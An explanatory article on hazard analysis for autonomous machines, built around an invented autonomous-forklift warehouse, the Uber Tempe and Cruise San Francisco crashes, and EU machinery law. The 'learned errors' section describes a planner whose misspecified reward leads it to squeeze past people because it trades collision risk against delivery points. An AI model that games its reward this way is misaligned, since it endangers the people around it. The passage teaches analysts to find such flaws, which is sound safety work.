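# Hazard analysis for autonomous and learning-based systems

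## Hazards, risk and what changes when a machine perceives, decides and learns

Hazard analysis is the branch of safety engineering that studies how a machine could hurt people. An analyst identifies the possible harms, traces each one to its causes and reports the findings to the designers, preferably while the design is still easy to change. Most of the standard methods grew out of work on aircraft, chemical plants and factory machinery, where designers decide in advance what the machine will do. These methods suit mobile robots, self-driving vehicles and other autonomous machines less well, because such machines perceive their surroundings and choose their own actions, often with software that learned its task from examples.

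Specialists differ on how poorly the established methods of hazard analysis fit autonomous and learning-based systems. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the established principles still hold but that engineers need to add to their methods. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024), which summarises a week of discussion among safety and machine-learning experts, concludes, however, that engineers lack a validated theory of how learned models fail, and that for now such models should be used only in functions whose failure people can accept. How serious the mismatch is depends largely on what the older methods assume, which a forklift truck with a human driver can illustrate.

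### Hazard, harm and risk

A hazard is a potential source of harm, and harm means physical injury or damage to health. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft revision of ISO 12100, the general international standard for machine safety, distinguishes a hazard from a hazardous situation, a circumstance that exposes a person to at least one hazard. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The draft's wording could still change, because DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026), the German standards body's edition of it, was open for public comment until 14 September 2026.

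A loaded pallet held three metres up by a forklift is a hazard even in an empty building. A worker who walks underneath creates a hazardous situation. If the pallet slides off the forks and breaks the worker's shoulder, the broken shoulder is the harm. The risk depends on how often people pass under raised loads, how likely a load is to slip, whether someone below could jump clear and how bad the injury would be. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), a machinery law most of which applies from 20 January 2027, lists similar factors for judging whole categories of machine, and adds the number of people affected and whether the injury is reversible.

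People often confuse hazard with risk, and the international electrical standards body IEC notes that the French word *risque* can mean either. *Hazard as a concept* (2019), a chapter in the OHS Body of Knowledge, an Australian reference work for safety professionals, describes the more troublesome mistake people often make of treating the failure of a control as a hazard. The chapter's test is to imagine the thing gone and ask whether any risk remains. A moving truck can still run someone over after its worn brakes are repaired, so the hazard is the moving truck, and the worn brakes are a control that has deteriorated.

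ISO uses "hazard" more loosely, and its draft also counts hazards that appear unexpectedly, such as crushing after an unintended start-up. This suits autonomous machines better, since so much of the danger lies in what they do at a particular moment. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a newer method that examines commands and feedback, goes further and treats a hazard as a state of the whole system that leads to a loss under some worst-case conditions in its surroundings.

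### The familiar hazards and the order of protection

Any machinery engineer could list most of the hazards of a forklift with a human driver. The truck can crush someone against a rack or tip over onto its driver. Its battery and wiring can cause electric shock or fire, and its hot parts can cause burns. Noise can damage hearing, and a badly designed seat can injure the driver's back over time.

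Crushing and collision are the main concerns for people on foot, with good reason. The National Safety Council, a US safety organisation, attributes 84 work-related deaths in 2024 to forklifts, along with 25,110 cases over 2023 and 2024 in which a worker needed time off, restricted duties or a transfer. Its forklift category also includes order pickers and powered platform trucks. US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for 2017 give more detail about pedestrians. Of 9,050 forklift injuries and illnesses that led to days away from work, 1,850, or about a fifth, involved pedestrians while the truck was being used for transport. The median pedestrian case led to 20 working days off, compared with 13 for all forklift cases and 8 for all workplace cases.

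The designer must deal with a hazard in a fixed order of preference, which is set out in European Union law and in ISO's draft. The designer first tries to remove the hazard or reduce the risk by changing the machine itself. A warehouse that moves goods by conveyor has no trucks to collide with, and a truck whose motor cannot exceed walking pace does less damage. Where risk remains, the designer adds guards, which are physical barriers, or protective devices, such as a sensor that cuts the drive when someone comes close. Warnings, training and instructions come last. This order makes sense because a hazard that has been removed needs no further attention, whereas a sensor has to work every time and a warning has to reach someone who heeds it.

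Three methods help analysts find hazards and their causes. A fault tree starts from one unwanted event, such as a truck striking a pedestrian, and breaks it down through AND and OR gates into the basic events that could cause it. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction. The analyst asks how each component could fail and traces the consequences up to the whole machine. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team combines each function with guidewords such as "no", "late" and "other than", and asks what would follow from each deviation, such as "brake late".

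### A warehouse with 20 autonomous trucks

Now suppose that the warehouse replaces its driven trucks with 20 autonomous ones. The warehouse and its numbers are invented. The trucks share the aisles with people who collect goods on foot. Each truck has a laser scanner that measures the distance to objects that cross a single horizontal plane at about shin height. The scanner misses anything wholly above or below that plane, such as the raised forks of another truck. Each truck also has a camera that feeds a learned person detector, and a learned planner that chooses its route and speed. A central program, the fleet manager, assigns the work. One remote operator serves all 20 trucks.

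McDermid and colleagues describe machines of this kind as a repeating cycle of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. On the truck, the scanner and camera supply distances and pixels. Software turns these into a description of the scene, such as a person four metres ahead walking left. The planner picks a speed and the motors carry it out, which changes the scene for the next cycle. McDermid and colleagues analyse the safety of the two halves of the cycle separately, because the description of the scene can be wrong, and the decision can be bad even when the description is perfect.

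The detector learned what a person looks like from examples, not from a rule that someone programmed. In machine learning, developers give a program many examples of a task, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its answers fit them. The program can then handle new cases if they are similar enough to the examples. Engineers call a difference between the training data and the conditions of use *distribution shift*. If the developers took all their pictures in summer, and the warehouse staff put on long dark coats in December, the detector may start to miss people even though every part of the truck works as it did in July. A good score on test pictures from the same summer would not reveal the problem.

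### Five assumptions behind the classical methods

Classical hazard analysis depends on five assumptions that engineers rarely write down, because they hold well enough for most machinery. Some were already doubtful for human-driven forklifts, and all five are less reliable for the autonomous fleet.

An analyst who asks what happens when a function is missing or late needs a complete list of functions. A brake's function can be specified as stopping a truck of a given weight within a given distance. "Drive sensibly past people who are busy" is harder to specify. McDermid and colleagues point out that designers can define the goals of autonomous machines only partly or implicitly. A person asked to drive from York to London fills in the details along the way, and when the driving is automated, a computer has to fill them in.

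Learning widens the gap because engineers write requirements about people and pallets, while a neural network works on pixels. Troubitsyna and colleagues call the mapping between the two an open challenge. Limits are easier to write down than good driving, though. For autonomous machines whose behaviour develops through machine learning, which the European Union calls "self-evolving" behaviour, EU rules require the control system to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. An analyst can check a truck against that boundary without defining sensible driving.

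**An autonomous machine can be dangerous even when no part has failed.** In FMEA, analysts examine how parts fail, and the basic events of a fault tree are usually failures too. This focus was reasonable when trucks had drivers, because analysts could cover the hydraulics and brakes and leave the risk of a driver taking a corner too fast to training and site rules. On the autonomous truck, the machine has to judge the corner. A detector that misses a kneeling worker may have no fault that a technician could find and repair.

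Troubitsyna and colleagues explain that engineers have fault models for conventional hardware and software. These are validated accounts of how things go wrong, and they help determine what to control and test. Engineers have nothing comparable for learned models. The car industry has responded with a separate standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", which McDermid and colleagues say is concerned with showing that nominal behaviour is safe. The concern also applies in warehouses. NIST, the US standards institute, refers to published accounts of accidents in which the onboard sensors of automated guided vehicles did not detect nearby workers. A sensor can miss a worker because it is broken or because the worker is outside its field of view, and the classical methods are much better at identifying the first cause.

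Automation has a good safety record where people stay out of the way. McDermid and colleagues cite London's Docklands Light Railway, which runs trains automatically on tracks with physical controls on access and a signalling system to govern traffic. Some rules in machinery law reflect a similar idea. The operator must be able to ensure from each control position that the danger zones are empty, or the control system must prevent a start while anyone is inside. Where neither is possible, the machine must give a warning, and people must have time to get clear or prevent the start.

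A press behind a fence can meet such rules easily, but a truck's danger zone moves with it down the aisle. This is also true of driven trucks, and the pedestrian injuries of 2017 show the danger, but a driver can at least look around before moving off. The European Union's regulation requires designers to adapt protection against contact, and against the psychological stress of working near the machine, to spaces that people and machines share. It doesn't specify how to show that a learned detector meets this requirement.

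Many safety arguments rely on an operator to notice a problem and intervene. McDermid and colleagues observe that autonomy reduces the human role, perhaps to no more than starting the machine, and that handing control back to a person may be impracticable or even unethical when the machine is outside the conditions it was built for.

In the warehouse, part of the difficulty is the operator's limited time. If each truck needs three minutes of help an hour, 20 trucks take up the operator's entire hour, even if no requests overlap. Watching 20 video feeds isn't a solution, because the European Union tells designers to avoid work that requires long periods of concentrated monitoring. Under its rules, a lost wireless connection also must not create a hazardous situation, so the truck must be able to make itself safe on its own. Stopping is usually enough, unless the truck blocks a fire exit.

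**Safeguards can fail together.** Engineers often use two safeguards in case one fails. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the scanner and the camera system each miss one person in 1,000. If the misses are unrelated, both will miss the same person about once in a million encounters. If a tenth of each safeguard's misses come from a shared cause, both will miss the same person about once in 10,000 encounters, a hundred times as often. ISO defines such common cause failures in its draft and notes that they make redundancy less effective.

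Engineers have long looked for shared causes of failure such as common power supplies and wiring. Perception adds shared causes in the aisle, which a wiring diagram doesn't show. A worker sitting on a low shelf with their legs drawn up is above the scanner's plane, and the detector's training pictures may include very few people in that posture, so two quite different sensors could both miss the worker. Two learned detectors could have even more in common if their developers trained them on the same pictures. Troubitsyna and colleagues warn against claiming diversity without proof that the components are sufficiently dissimilar. They leave open whether combining several learned components of low integrity makes a system more dependable, and how an analyst would identify the causes that such components share.

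## Kinds of hazard that conventional machinery does not have

Machines that perceive, decide and learn have six kinds of hazard that are absent or weaker in a human-driven truck or a fenced-in press: performance limits, learned errors, unsafe decisions, interaction hazards, emergent hazards and changes in behaviour. These kinds overlap, and a single accident can involve several, as two crashes on American roads did. Separating them is still useful because their causes differ, and a sensor's data sheet, for example, won't show an analyst that the training images were bad.

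### Performance limits with nothing broken

Car engineers call a limitation of a sensor or algorithm a *functional insufficiency* if it can cause a hazard even though nothing has broken. They call the circumstance in which it leads to the hazard a *triggering condition*. *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025) analyses a small driverless vehicle that carries parts between machines in a factory. In one scenario, glare makes the vehicle misread a shiny floor as open space. The camera works and the software runs as intended. The functional insufficiency is the software's poor handling of reflections, and the triggering condition is the glare.

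The limit can also lie in the specification. Suppose the designers of the warehouse trucks required the detector to find people who are standing or walking. A mechanic lying on a low trolley to inspect a rack is doing neither, so a detector that misses him still meets its specification.

An autonomous truck depends on perception, whereas a press that repeats a fixed program hardly does. The analyst therefore has to list everything the truck must detect, then find out at what size, posture, distance and light level detection fails and whether the truck can recognize the failure. Glare dazzles human drivers too, but a driver who can't see usually knows it and slows down.

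### Learned errors

A learned component can acquire a rule that nobody wrote or wanted, for example from a misleading cue. Suppose that every person in the training pictures wore a yellow high-visibility vest. Training favours whatever pattern produces correct answers, and a yellow vest is easier to pick out than a human shape, so the detector would learn to respond to vests. It would do well on test pictures from the same warehouse, but it would miss a visitor in a grey jacket and make the vehicle brake for a vest on a hook. Distribution shift, as with the dark coats in December, causes similar misses.

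A badly specified reward can also make a planner dangerous. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward based on the results. Suppose the planner earns 1 point for each pallet delivered and loses 100 for hitting someone, and that squeezing past a person instead of waiting saves time worth 0.05 of a pallet. Training will favour squeezing past whenever the probability of contact is below 0.05 ÷ 100, or 1 in 2,000. If the actual probability is 1 in 10,000 and the trucks meet people 1,000 times a day, the fleet will hit someone about every ten days. A larger penalty would help, but the planner would still lose no points for close passes that frighten people without touching them.

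Fixed programs also contain wrong rules, but someone wrote those rules and a reviewer can find them. Learned errors could count as performance limits, but they need separate attention because their causes lie in the training data or the reward. The analyst should therefore ask the developers what else nearly all the training pictures of people had in common, and which dangerous actions the system could be rewarded for.

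### Unsafe decisions from adequate perception

A machine that perceives its surroundings perfectly can still decide badly, sometimes by doing what its designers consider safe. On a press, stopping is nearly always the right response to trouble, so the designer can wire it in. On a forklift truck, the right response depends on the situation. A hard stop with a load three metres up may throw the load off the forks. If the truck has trapped a worker against a rack, a human driver would get out and look. Stopping leaves the worker trapped, and driving off to clear the aisle may drag him.

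A *minimal risk condition* is the stable stop that an automated vehicle should reach when it can't continue its journey. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that such a stop need not minimise risk in any objective sense, and calls the term at best a relative statement. An analyst should therefore look for the situation in which each fallback, such as stopping, pulling over or waiting for help, would do the most harm.

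### Interaction hazards

People and machines can endanger each other even when each behaves as the designers expected. Sometimes it is unclear who is in control. The remote operator takes over a truck to free it from a jammed pallet, the connection drops for two seconds, and the planner resumes driving while the operator still believes she controls the brakes. In other cases people trust the machine too much. A worker who has seen the trucks stop for him 500 times may step out without looking, and he will look less as the trucks' record improves. People also misjudge what a machine is about to do. When a truck slows for a corner, someone may think it is letting them cross.

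Driven trucks have a weaker version of these hazards, because drivers and pedestrians who misunderstand each other can make eye contact or shout, and one person holds the controls throughout. For the autonomous truck, the analyst should ask at every handover who controls the brakes and how each party would know. It also helps to imagine what someone would expect of the trucks after working beside them for a month.

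### Emergent hazards in groups

Suppose a pallet spills in the main aisle and all 20 trucks calculate the same detour, through an area where people pack boxes on foot. One truck used to pass through every ten minutes, and now one passes every 30 seconds. No truck has made an error, and the problem does not appear in the description of any single truck. Something similar can happen on public roads. Koopman cites a newspaper report from August 2023 of a long line of robotaxis that stopped and clogged streets in San Francisco's North Beach.

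Autonomous trucks that run copies of one program tend to respond in the same way at the same moment, so they can block one another and stay stuck. Human drivers also cause jams, but they differ from one another, and eventually one backs up or waves another through. The analyst should therefore ask what would happen if every truck did the same sensible thing at once. The number of possible encounters also grows quickly with the size of the fleet. Twenty trucks form 190 pairs, and an analysis of one truck alone does not cover the encounters between them.

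### Behaviour that changes after the analysis

Conventional machines change mostly through gradual wear and through modifications that someone has to make on the machine itself. But a software update can change 20 trucks overnight. Suppose an update reduces the number of people a detector misses from 10 to 5 in every 10,000 encounters, but within those totals the number missed while carrying boxes rises from 1 to 4. The supplier can truthfully say that it has halved the miss rate, even though the risk to people carrying boxes has quadrupled.

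If the truck keeps learning in service, its behaviour can change without a new release to prompt a review. The workplace can also change, which makes an unchanged detector less reliable. Chambers warns that reassessment at fixed intervals or after set triggers can miss risks that vary over time. For each conclusion in the hazard analysis, someone needs to ask whether it holds only for the current software version, and who would notice if it stopped being true.

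### Tempe, March 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a lit road away from any crosswalk. The vehicle was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system, and an Uber employee sat at the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the vehicle's data, and its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the following record of how the software classified the woman.

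| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the Volvo's path |
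| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the Volvo's path |

The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough, but the software mispredicted her path. It based its predictions on an object's class and previous positions. Whenever it changed an object's class, it discarded the previous positions, and it treated unknown objects as stationary. As a result, it treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, most of them standing still or moving along the next lane.

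The system logged no sensor or system failure on the trip, so this was a performance limit, much of it in the specification. Uber's design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Its managers had every reason to expect them, since the company used motorised dummies to train its operators for such encounters and its test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. The NTSB's explanation cites these design choices and not any flaw in training data, so it is unclear whether a learned error contributed.

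By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software's perception was good enough, because it showed a bicycle directly ahead, but its decision was unsafe. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking because it was concerned that false alarms would cause needless violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. By then hard braking could not prevent it, so the software sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. The Volvo hit the woman at 39 mph.

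Uber had also limited the braking to a deceleration of 7 m/s² and the rate at which it could build up to 5 m/s³. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures puts the Volvo about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. By the same calculation, braking at the full 7 m/s² from that moment would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph, but with the limit on build-up the speed would still have been about 35 mph, so removing the delay alone would have achieved little. After the crash Uber removed the delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a collision and raised the build-up limit fourfold.

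The operator was the main safeguard in an emergency, and she was watching a television show on her phone. She had looked down for about a third of the time the vehicle was moving, including most of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. It also criticised Uber for not recognising the risk of *automation complacency*, the poor monitoring that sets in when an automated system seldom fails. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one about five months before the crash, and supervisors rarely checked the cabin video.

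The design of the delay made this interaction hazard worse. The delay was meant partly to let the operator take over, but the software did not alert her when the delay began. It alerted her only 0.2 seconds before impact.

Uber had also disabled a conventional safeguard, the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere and the brakes could not prioritize competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its own system active. The car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to less than 10 mph before impact in the other three. Those simulations assumed ideal sensors and a steady walk in a straight line, so they probably overstate the system's performance somewhat. However, in a British test with a crash dummy, the standard car also either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

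### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a woman in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries. Cruise (2024) filed a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent with California's utilities regulator. Both firms were working for the companies involved. Stanford CIS (2024), a centre at Stanford Law School, noted that the public version of the technical analysis was heavily redacted and that Exponent had a reputation for working with defendants. Koopman merged the two accounts into one timeline and advised readers to assume that both present Cruise as favourably as possible.

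The empty robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side when their light turned green. The woman stepped into the crosswalk ahead of them against the pedestrian signal. She took 2.6 seconds to cross the robotaxi's lane, and in that time the robotaxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the way before it arrived. The prediction was correct, but this is still one of the clearest recorded cases of an unsafe decision made with adequate perception. Koopman objects that accelerating towards her left less time to react to a surprise, and that California law requires drivers to slow down for people in crosswalks.

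She then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The robotaxi's software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not evaluate that possibility. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph and threw her towards the robotaxi, whose software stopped tracking her continuously about a second later. She entered the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. According to Exponent, braking at that instant would have avoided hitting her, but the software issued its braking command about half a second later. The robotaxi struck her at 18.6 mph and its left front wheel ran over her.

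The car stopped 1.8 seconds after hitting the woman, and a twentieth of a second later it set off again to pull over. Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade publication, summarised the three errors that Exponent found behind this. The system failed to detect where the woman was, registered a side impact when the front bumper had hit her and had the car's position wrong. The car's body had partly hidden her from its lidar, the laser sensors that measure distance. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them.

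The car stopped dragging the woman because a malfunction monitor registered wheel slip as a loss of driving ability. Her body had resisted the car's movement, which made one wheel spin. The car slowed to a halt 8.8 seconds after the first contact and might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. As in Tempe, the investigators identified no hardware or software failure as a source of the accident.

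A performance limit had therefore led to an unsafe decision, but better sensors were not the only possible remedy. Cruise's software already treated any small or unclassified object it hit as a possible person. Koopman argues that a car in that situation should stay where it is until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath. Exponent accepted that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without investigating.

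Cruise's remote assistants in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what was happening. By then the car was already pulling over, and the design gave them no chance to prevent the dragging that followed. The interaction hazard continued inside the company, where the incident team learned of the dragging from an engineer's message at 3:45 the next morning.

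Koopman also suggests that Cruise may have wanted the car to move so quickly because stranded robotaxis had blocked traffic in San Francisco that summer and drawn heavy criticism of the company. If this plausible conjecture is right, an attempt to deal with a fleet-wide hazard made a single car more dangerous after a collision. An analyst should check for similar trade-offs whenever designers change a fallback to keep traffic moving.

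California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, after officials complained that the company had not told them about the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that employees had tried to show regulators the full video, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but had not pointed out the dragging. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and its chief executive resigned. It later paid the woman more than $8 million, according to a press report cited by Koopman (2024) in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*.

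### How new are these hazards?

A sceptic could argue that these two accidents involved only familiar software and human-factors hazards, and much of the Tempe crash supports this view. The NTSB cites 1993 laboratory research on automation complacency and its own 1997 report on the grounding of a passenger ship. Discarding an object's previous positions was an ordinary design decision that a reviewer could have questioned and Uber's engineers later reversed. When Uber simulated the crash with revised software, the vehicle began to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber also had no dedicated safety manager at the time, which would have been a failing at any company testing heavy machinery near the public.

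McDermid and colleagues would accept part of this argument, since they still want engineers to look for single points of failure, for example. Chambers makes a stronger claim for novelty, arguing that established methods such as HAZOP were developed around deterministic systems and fail to capture risks such as dependence on training data. But he proposes keeping those methods and adding new guidewords and failure modes, which suggests considerable continuity. In his case study, most of the AI-related hazards came from data and algorithms, but this doesn't settle the question, because he excluded hardware faults from the assessment and reports no comparison with the unmodified methods.

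A hazard can be called new in kind if a competent reviewer could not find its cause by reading what people wrote, such as the specification, the program and the operating procedures. Learned errors are new in this sense because their cause is often not there. No one wrote a line of code to make the detector look for yellow vests, so the developers can't correct it by editing a line. They have to retrain the model, which may make it worse at something else it did well. Hazards from further learning in service are also new in kind, because the machine's behaviour changes without anyone having written the change.

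Most of the others differ from older hazards in degree. Sensors have always had limits, but some are easy to specify. A light curtain stops a press when a hand breaks a beam, and its maker can state its limit as a single size. A person detector's limit may depend on the combination of posture, clothing, lighting and background. Just 5 postures, 10 types of clothing, 6 kinds of lighting and 8 backgrounds give 2,400 combinations. Automatic fallbacks could do harm before autonomous vehicles existed, but a driver used to choose among them on the spot, and now a designer has to choose in advance for situations nobody has seen. Interaction hazards have spread from trained operators to untrained passers-by, who may not realise that the vehicle has no driver. Groups of drivers produced emergent hazards long before fleets did, but their vehicles did not all run identical software. Ordinary updates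 are also an old problem, but one release can now change how a whole fleet responds to people.

The distinction affects what an analyst can reasonably expect of a company. Cruise employees described tracking a pedestrian through such a collision as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies that developers' impressions of what is reasonable shouldn't override methodical safety engineering. Adverse events caused by other road users are not new, and neither are people who cross the road in the wrong place. Uber had trained its operators to watch for such pedestrians while it tested software that made no provision for them.

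## Setting the scope of the analysis and meeting the legal duties

An analyst can catch a gap like Uber's early, while writing down what the machine will do, where it will work and who will be there. This description sets the scope of the analysis, and it deserves care because few analysts look for hazards involving places, weather or people outside that scope.

### Describing the machine and its surroundings

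The description starts with the machine's tasks, including the routine ones. The warehouse trucks carry pallets between the loading dock and the racks, but they also queue, drive to their chargers and stand still while a technician works on them. Eventually, someone will also have to tow a truck with a flat battery.

The next part of the scope is the *operational design domain* (ODD), the conditions in which the designers intend the truck to work autonomously, such as places, speeds, light and weather. A useful ODD contains figures. For example, it specifies 100 lux at floor level instead of "good lighting", so that anyone with a cheap light meter can check it.

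The list of people should cover everyone who may be present, with or without permission. It should include cleaners, contractors, visitors, fire crews and people with no site training, such as a lorry driver who comes in looking for a toilet. The analysis should also list other machines, such as a floor scrubber, roller doors or a hired forklift with a driver.

Analysts also have to consider *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which the European Union's machinery law defines as use that the instructions don't intend but that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". For example, a picker in a hurry may step in front of a truck because he knows it will stop. Someone will eventually hang a jacket over a camera or ride on the forks.

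For remote staff, the description should record what they can see, which commands they can give, how long a command takes to arrive and how many trucks they look after. It should not treat them as a means of emergency braking. *Main changes between Annex I of machinery directive 2006/42/CE and Annex III* (2023) lists a new rule that the control system of an autonomous mobile machine must perform its safety functions by itself, even when a remote supervisor orders its actions. The European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC wrote this summary four months before the law was adopted.

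### How a careless ODD hides a hazard

Suppose the designers limit the trucks to "dry, level indoor floors". The floor by the dock doors will still get wet, because the doors stand open in the rain and water drips from the lorries. An analyst who takes the limit literally will wrongly cross wet floors off the worksheet.

Some invented figures show what the analyst would miss. A truck travelling at 2 m/s takes half a second to react and then brakes at 2 m/s² on dry concrete. It travels 1 metre before the brakes act and another metre while braking. If the scanner stops the truck for anyone within 2.5 metres, the truck stops with half a metre to spare. On wet concrete the same brakes may manage only 0.8 m/s², and braking alone takes 2.5 metres. The truck would hit a person standing 2.5 metres away at about 1.3 m/s.

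Nothing in the truck measures how wet the floor is, so it would cross this limit without detecting it. For every limit in an ODD, the analyst should therefore ask how the truck would detect that it had crossed the limit, and what it would do next. If the truck can't detect the crossing or respond safely, the designers can widen the ODD and make the truck safe in the wider conditions. At 1 m/s the truck stops in about 1.1 metres even on the wet floor, so a lower speed limit near the dock would address the hazard from rain.

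The law's safety requirements apply under the conditions that the manufacturer foresees and also in "foreseeable abnormal situations", which leaves little room to exclude an ordinary condition such as rain at a loading dock from the analysis.

A narrow ODD also has a drawback, because the truck leaves it more often. Each exit needs a safe response and may take some of the remote operator's limited time.

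### Surveying the surroundings

Analysts usually begin with the machine's tasks and ask how each could go wrong, so they can easily overlook things unrelated to any task. *Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis* (ESHA), a method for mobile robots, starts from the surroundings instead. The analyst lists what is there, from floors and lighting to fixed objects, loose objects, animals and people, and asks what would happen if the robot met each item, failed to notice it or mistook it for something else.

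In the warehouse, such a survey might find an electrician on a ladder replacing a lamp. None of the truck's tasks involves ladders. The scanner detects the ladder's feet as two narrow posts. The planner treats posts as fixed and routes the truck past them with 20 centimetres to spare. The pallet on the forks is wider than the truck and catches the ladder. The electrician falls from four metres, although the truck never touches him. An analysis organised around the task "carry pallet" could find this hazard only if someone happened to think of ladders.

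A survey's findings depend on when it is done. An analyst who visits a warehouse at eleven on a Tuesday morning will see pickers and packers but miss the night cleaners, the Friday delivery rush and the low winter sun through the dock doors. It helps to return at those times and to ask the staff what they have seen in the aisles that shouldn't have been there. Somebody also has to incorporate the findings into the design, which Uber failed to do in Tempe.

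### York's guidance on operating context

Researchers at the University of York have built this kind of scoping into a wider process called SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments). McDermid and colleagues describe its eight phases, which lead to a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. They start with the operating context because the same humanoid robot presents different hazards in a retirement home and in a factory.

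In the opening phase, engineers define what the machine will do autonomously. They then write an *operational domain model* (York's more general term for an ODD) and a set of operating scenarios, and validate both. For the truck, a scenario could be "collect a pallet from the dock while a lorry driver watches from the ramp". In the next phase, the engineers look for hazards one scenario at a time, which McDermid and colleagues consider the only realistic approach in complex surroundings.

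SACE requires engineers to justify their scope as well as document it. The safety case must include a claim that the model covers every element of the surroundings that could affect safe operation, with a validation report as evidence. No one can prove such a claim about a busy warehouse, and McDermid and colleagues themselves list the sufficiency of the scenarios as a concern. But a reviewer can challenge an explicit claim of completeness, for example by asking whether the model covers ladders.

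A separate phase covers operation outside the domain, because McDermid and colleagues think it unrealistic to assume that the machine will always stay inside it. The engineers also have to plan how the machine enters and leaves the domain safely. In a power cut, for example, the truck's camera is no longer useful in the dark, though its laser scanner still works. If the truck kept driving, it would have only one of its two safeguards while people hurried to the exits.

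### A scope statement for the forklift

A short scope statement for the trucks could look like this. As before, the warehouse and its figures are invented.

| Item | What the analysis covers |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Carrying pallets of up to 1,000 kg between dock and racks, lifting them to 6 m, queuing, charging, standing still for cleaning and repair, being towed |
| Places | Dock, main aisle, rack aisles and charging bay, plus the packing area when a blocked aisle forces a detour |
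| Conditions | Up to 2 m/s, or 1 m/s within 10 m of a dock door; at least 100 lux; floors wet or dry, without ice or oil |
| People | Pickers, packers, technicians, cleaners, contractors, lorry drivers, visitors and fire crews, in any posture and clothing |
| Other machines | All 20 trucks and the fleet manager, a floor scrubber, roller doors, hired forklifts with drivers |
| Foreseeable misuse | Stepping out to make a truck stop, riding on the forks, covering a sensor, leaving pallets in an aisle |
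| Remote staff | One operator for 20 trucks, who can reroute or restart a truck but whom no safety function depends on |
| Just outside the ODD | Power cut, smoke, ice at the dock, spilled oil, lost connection; for each, how the truck detects it and what it does |

Because the row on people covers them "in any posture and clothing", the analyst must consider the mechanic on his trolley and the worker sitting on a low shelf, whom the truck may fail to detect. Narrowing the row to "trained staff wearing high-visibility vests" would make the detector look better on paper, but it would leave out the lorry driver, who would still walk in.

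### What the machinery law requires

European Union Regulation 2023/1230, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires the manufacturer to ensure that a risk assessment is carried out. The assessment begins by setting the machine's limits, including its foreseeable misuse. Annex III contains the safety requirements, and its Part B extends the assessment in two ways that matter for autonomous trucks.

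One extension covers hazards that could arise during the machine's life from the "intended evolution" of its self-evolving behaviour, as far as the manufacturer can foresee them when the machine goes on sale. If the trucks learn from experience which routes are quickest, the manufacturer has to consider outcomes such as trucks cutting through the packing area at lunchtime. The words "foreseeable" and "intended" limit the duty, and it is less clear that the duty covers a gradual change that nobody wanted.

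The other extension covers risks from interactions between machines arranged and controlled to work as a whole towards the same end. Twenty trucks under one fleet manager seem to fit this, so the manufacturer of the whole would have to analyse the detour that sends them all through the packing area. A warehouse company that combines trucks from one supplier with a fleet manager from another may itself be that manufacturer, because the legal definition includes those who make a product for their own use. A hired forklift with a driver is probably not part of the whole, but its encounters with the trucks still belong in the ordinary risk assessment.

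Section 1.2.1 of Annex III restricts what a machine may learn. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even during a learning phase. For example, a truck could learn that one aisle is busy at ten o'clock, but it could not learn to shorten its scanner's stopping zone from 2.5 to 1.5 metres to reduce needless stops. To let the machine learn a setting that affects a safety function, the manufacturer would have to analyse every value the setting might reach. Most manufacturers will presumably find it easier to exclude such settings from learning or to finish the learning before delivery.

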